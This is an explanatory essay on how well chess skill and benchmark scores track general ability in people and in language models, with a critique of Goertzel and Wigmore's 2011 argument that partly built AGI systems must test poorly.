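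Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, combined 19 studies, with 1,779 participants in total, that compared people's chess skill with at least one cognitive ability. The average correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was about the same for reasoning about unfamiliar problems (0.24), short-term memory (0.25), speed at simple mental tasks (0.24) and acquired knowledge such as vocabulary (0.22). In a correction with the same title, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) fixed a mistake in how they had handled several measurements of the same people. This lowered the average to 0.22, and the correlations with acquired knowledge and mental speed were no longer statistically significant.

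A correlation of 0.22 is weak. Suppose that chess skill and cognitive ability both follow a bell curve, and pick two players at random. The stronger player also has the higher cognitive ability with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. For 0.22 this is about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. If Anna beats Ben at chess, the likelihood ratio in favour of Anna being the cleverer of the two is therefore 57/43, or about 1.3.

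The relationship seems to be even weaker among experienced players. Burgoyne and colleagues originally found that chess skill had a correlation of 0.32 with reasoning about unfamiliar problems in young people and 0.11 in adults. But all the adults were ranked players and most of the young people were not, so the difference could be due to either age or experience. Ranked players are also closer to each other in strength, which lowers any correlation. Overall IQ had an average correlation of only 0.10 with chess skill across six results, but one of these, from a group of elite young players, was −0.51. Without it, the average rises to 0.24.

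Whether someone plays chess at all may be a better sign of general ability than how well they play. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive tests, which would be 7 or 8 points on an IQ scale. This could be because cleverer people are more likely to take up chess, or because playing it improves cognitive ability.

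Studies of chess lessons in schools can help decide between these. Sala and Gobet, in *Beyond the 64 Squares*, combined 24 studies with 5,221 participants. Children who had chess lessons did better afterwards than those who did not, by 0.34 standard deviations overall and 0.38 in mathematics. But most of the studies compared them with children who carried on with normal school, so the benefit might have come from the excitement of a new activity or an enthusiastic instructor. Only one study gave a comparison group another new activity, and there the effect of chess was just 0.10.

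*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) describes two later, better-controlled experiments by the same researchers in Italian primary schools. In one, with 233 pupils, some classes had 25 hours of chess, others had 25 hours of checkers, and the rest had only their normal lessons. On a six-question mathematics test, the adjusted averages were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for checkers and 1.83 for normal lessons, and the differences were not statistically significant. In the other, with 52 pupils, 15 hours of chess or Go replaced some mathematics and science lessons, and chess again gave no significant advantage. Both experiments were small, but a British trial also found no difference in mathematics, science or literacy a year later between 1,965 pupils who had chess lessons and 1,900 who did not.

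In people, chess skill is a weak sign of abilities they mostly had before they learned the game. But training on games improved some language models' scores in other subjects, which is one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions about machines from people.

### Why the correlation need not hold among machines

In the comments on Goertzel and Wigmore's 2011 essay about measuring progress toward AGI, Goertzel used verbal analogies as an example. A typical problem is to find the word that is to "foot" as "glove" is to "hand". People who are good at these problems tend to be good at many other useful things, but the programs of the time that solved them reasonably well were as limited as ANALOGY, which solved geometric puzzles.

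Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks, like Chollet, that intelligence is closer to the rate at which a system gains skill than to the skill it has at a given moment. People start life with fairly similar skills, so an adult's skill is a rough guide to how fast that person learns. Computer systems can start with almost any level of skill, and Deep Blue started with most of its skill built in, so its chess results are a poor guide to how fast it could learn.

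A simplified version of this can be put into numbers. Let a system's skill after time $t$ be $S = S_0 + Lt$, where $S_0$ is its starting skill and $L$ is its learning rate. If starting skill and learning rate are unrelated, and every system has had the same time to learn, the correlation between present skill and learning rate is

$$\rho = \frac{t\,\sigma_L}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + t^2\sigma_L^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_0$ measures how much starting skills vary, and $t\,\sigma_L$ measures how much the systems vary in what they have learned since. If starting skills vary half as much as learning, the correlation is 0.89. If they vary ten times as much, as they might in a mixed collection of computer programs, it falls to 0.10. (People also differ in how much they practise, which is one reason the measured correlations for chess are far below 0.89.)

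The correlation between chess skill and general ability depends on which systems we compare. Chess skill would be almost useless as a measure of general ability in a group that contained Deep Blue, a spam filter and a tax calculator. Language models are much more alike, because they have broadly similar designs, start from random numbers and learn from much of the same text.

### One factor in the scores of language models

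Russell Wallace, a subscriber to an AGI mailing list, pointed out in response to the 2011 essay that a system that does brilliantly on one test might be able to do many other things, or none. He wanted a test made up of many different tasks. AI companies now routinely report results on dozens of benchmarks, so researchers can check how closely models' scores on one test correlate with their scores on the others.

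They often use factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between scores. In the simplest case, every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$. With $K$ tests, the share of all the variation in scores that lies along a single dimension is then

$$\frac{1 + (K - 1)\,r}{K}$$

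With 12 unrelated tests, the share is only about 8 percent. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks from July 2026. The average correlation was 0.79, for which the formula gives a share of 81 percent. The actual share was 79.4 percent.

Other studies give similar results. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single dimension accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) almost 70 percent. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found 66 percent in a much larger and older group of models. The studies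 define this percentage in slightly different ways.

| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Share along one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

The usual figure for people is 40 to 60 percent, so language models differ from each other more uniformly than people do, at least on these tests.

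The number of further factors depends partly on the researcher's rule for counting them. Zhu's main rule gives one factor, but Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, used a looser rule on 60 models and 44 benchmarks and found eight. They also warn that the analogy with human testing is mathematical rather than cognitive, so a general factor in the scores doesn't show that a model has anything like a general mental ability.

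The general factor is still useful for prediction. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with tools, using the other eleven benchmarks. The average of a model's other scores accounted for 77 percent of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81 percent, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. An employer could therefore learn a lot about a language model's likely score on an office-work test from tests that have little to do with office work.

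### Where chess falls

Neither Zhu's benchmarks nor Krakauer's main five include games, so we can't learn from these analyses how closely chess follows the general factor. Epoch AI does include its chess puzzles in its general index of AI capabilities, which covers 264 models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, including one called Mystery Game Puzzles. An earlier version of the index combined 39 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension described the scores very well. (Epoch named the main remaining pattern "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.) That fit is only indirect evidence about chess, since one benchmark out of dozens could fit badly without affecting the overall result much.

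Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate correlation between chess and programming scores, which is more direct evidence that chess scores reflect general ability. But there are large exceptions, such as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which has a higher chess rating than some much more capable models. Chess scores probably track general ability fairly well among models with similar chess training, and poorly when that training differs.

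Epoch AI compared models' scores on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, or 0.68 when the two came from different categories. If chess behaved like a typical benchmark, the formula used for Anna and Ben would give about a 76 percent chance that the better of two models at chess would also do better on another test, for a likelihood ratio of about 3. Chess skill would then be much more informative about models than it is about people, but only for ordinary language models. A model with a chess engine inside it, such as Queen, would not belong to the same population.

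### What size, training data and release dates could explain

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so test scores will correlate strongly in any group of models that spans several years. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* gives this caution about its own figures. Krakauer removed the time trend by comparing each model with the score expected for its release date, and the share of variation along one dimension fell from 90 to 77 percent. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the main factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of that drop is very uncertain, and its 95 percent interval includes zero. Most of the general factor remained in both studies.

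Model size could explain some of what remains. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that size accounted for about 25 percent of the differences in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. According to Zhu, Kearns also adjusted scores on another leaderboard for the improvement expected from a model's size, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size clearly matters, but a model that does better than others of its size on one test still tends to do better on the rest.

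Training data is harder to adjust for because companies rarely publish it. Krakauer suggests that the correlations might come from overlapping data rather than a shared mechanism of thought. Overlap alone can't explain the correlations, because data that every model has can't account for differences between models. But a company that collects more and better text will usually get more about law, medicine and programming together, and its model will then improve at all three.

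The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate in this way without any single general ability. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 skills, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. A language model might likewise have thousands of separate skills that it learned from different parts of its training text. Its scores would rise together, and one score would still help predict the others.

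Ilić and Gignac thought their results were better evidence of achievement than of intelligence. In Wang's terms, the general factor mostly reflects what models can do now and is weaker evidence of how quickly they would learn something new. A high score on one test is a good sign that a language model can do many other things for which it also had training data, but a weaker sign that it could learn a job for which it had none.

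Krakauer also thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four tests, its share was 92 percent for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 percent for those released after September 2024, but the later group contained only four models. In Zhu's larger and more recent sample, the share was 79 percent, which gives little sign that the factor is disappearing, although the tests were different.

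### The argument that half-built systems must look bad

All these studies concern systems that already work. A team that is halfway through building a general architecture is in a different position, and Goertzel and Wigmore argued in 2011 that tests of such a system are likely to mislead. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human-level general intelligence depends on several components working together. Suppose there are ten. A system with all ten has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six can hardly do anything.
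2. For any given task, there is a program that is much simpler than any six of these components and does the task much better than those six on their own.
3. On any test, then, a simple narrow program will beat a partly built general system.
4. Poor results, and defeats by narrow programs, therefore don't show that a project is on the wrong path.

The first step is the cognitive synergy hypothesis. Goertzel and Wigmore call the stronger claim in the next step "tricky cognitive synergy", using "tricky" for properties that depend sensitively on the details of a system. They had practical reasons to believe it. A component that has to work with nine others needs more flexibility than one that works alone, and they had found that fitting a process into OpenCog usually took more effort than preparing a similar one for separate use. They didn't claim to have proved anything, and they chose ten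 components only for illustration.

A small model shows how synergy could make progress look so poor. Suppose every task needs five of the ten components, and each of the 252 possible sets of five is equally common. The system can do a task only if it has all five.

| Components in place | Share of tasks the system can do |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 8.3% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

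A team with six components has built 60 percent of the system, yet its score is still very low. But the table also shows that synergy doesn't hide progress completely. On a test with 1,000 tasks, adding the seventh component would raise the score from about 24 to about 83, so the team could see the improvement. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that narrow programs would score well enough to make even 83 look unimpressive. Goertzel added in the comments that a collection of specialised programs would also have a better average than a general system until the general system was fairly advanced.

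Tom Michael, a commenter who worked in neuropsychology, saw something similar in people with brain injuries. Damage to many parts of the brain can impair working memory or planning, because these abilities depend on several parts working together. Goertzel and Wigmore suggested that two thirds of a human brain might not be much use.

The history of animal intelligence seems to count against the 2011 argument. Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, wanted a test that would give meaningful results for both primitive and advanced systems. He compared this to evolution, in which the basic abilities that mammals use to find food and avoid threats came before more advanced human ones. Each of our ancestors had to survive with the brain it had, so there must be at least one path to human intelligence along which every stage is useful. A defender of the 2011 argument could correctly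 reply that a mouse has a complete mouse brain, not a human brain with parts missing, but this suggests that a team could build a series of complete simpler systems and test each one.

### Whether the argument shields a project from evidence

If poor results don't count against a project, it is hard to see what would. Suppose a project on the right path would produce a poor result with probability 0.95, and one on the wrong path with probability 0.98. Each poor result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.97. If we initially give the project a 10 percent chance of being on the right path, ten independent poor results would lower that only to about 7.5 percent, so the team could go on for decades without losing much credibility.

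Goertzel and Wigmore expected this objection and replied that they weren't trying to avoid having their work measured. They wrote that they would celebrate if someone found a rigorous test that could convince sceptics and funders. This answers a suspicion about their motives, but it is still difficult to decide whether to fund the project, because an honest team on the wrong path could give the same reply.

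The argument also removes one of the project's own ways to win support. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011), which Goertzel co-wrote, repeats a warning that an architecture that meets some of the requirements for AGI may not extend to the rest. Good partial results therefore don't guarantee general ability. If poor ones are uninformative as well, outsiders have to judge the project mainly by whether they believe its theory. Goertzel accepted in the comments that a team can measure progress if it assumes its own approach is right, and said that the hard part is finding a measure that doesn't depend on that assumption.

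He also made a prediction that makes the argument easier to test. If systems were tested on a wide variety of unannounced tasks, he thought most AGI programs would do very badly until they reached a critical level of completeness. Their abilities would then jump and keep improving steadily. A team that completed its design and saw no jump would have good reason to doubt the design, although it could always decide that one more component was missing.

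### What the record since 2011 shows

General language models have improved on many tests at once. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a test of difficult questions from many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8 percent. By November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools. The tools may account for some of the rise, but scores also rose on quite different tests. Among the 19 models in Krakauer's main analysis, scores trended upward by 9 percentage points a year on a test of general knowledge and 34 points a year on competition mathematics. The best rating on Kolasani and colleagues' chess benchmark roughly doubled.

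This counts against the 2011 argument. Models that were clearly not AGI did useful work, and each generation could do more of it. If a partly built general system could hardly do anything, we would expect low scores everywhere until shortly before AGI arrived. The claim about narrow programs has also become hard to defend for broad tests. Stockfish still beats every language model at chess, but a program that did well on Humanity's Last Exam would need to know about so many subjects that it would hardly be narrow.

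Text compression is another example. In the comments on the 2011 essay, Josh Jordan suggested measuring progress toward AGI with the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a large text file as much as possible. Goertzel doubted that this would work because, he wrote, the easiest way to make small gains was to improve the program's probabilistic modelling slightly, which he didn't think would lead anywhere interesting. To compress text, a program predicts what comes next, and a word to which it gave probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a word with a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits. Language models are trained to reduce this same number of bits. Years of gradual improvement at it led to systems that can write programs and prove theorems, though the prize had little to do with their development.

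One reply from defenders of the argument is that it was about systems with separate components, like OpenCog, whereas a language model is mostly one large network that learns everything together. This would save the argument for OpenCog, but Goertzel and Wigmore intended it to apply more widely, and wrote that the same thing could happen in a system with no distinct parts, only quantities that vary continuously. The success of language models also suggests that a team worried about synergy could choose a design whose intermediate versions work.

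Another reply is that the companies improved each score separately by training their models for well-known tests. Krakauer notes that AI companies do optimise for known benchmarks, and this probably inflates some results. It explains results on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 less convincingly, because the companies could prepare only for that general type of game.

Those games fit Goertzel's prediction better than most of the record does. The rise in scores between March and September 2026 looks like the jump he expected. Some of the suddenness comes from the squared scoring, though, which can make steady gains in efficiency look like a leap. A system that cuts its actions from five times the human number to 1.25 times raises its score for a level from 4 to 64 percent. And the models that failed in March could already write software and solve difficult mathematics problems, which is far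 more than hardly anything.

The hardest reply to refute is that language models may still lack some essential component, such as the ability to keep learning after training ends. Their high scores would then show great progress on tests but leave open how much work remains before AGI. Nobody can rule this out in advance, but it is a much weaker claim than the one from 2011, because its defenders accept that broad scores can show real gains in ability long before a system is complete. To make it testable, they would have to say which tasks the missing component would make possible and check whether models keep failing at them.
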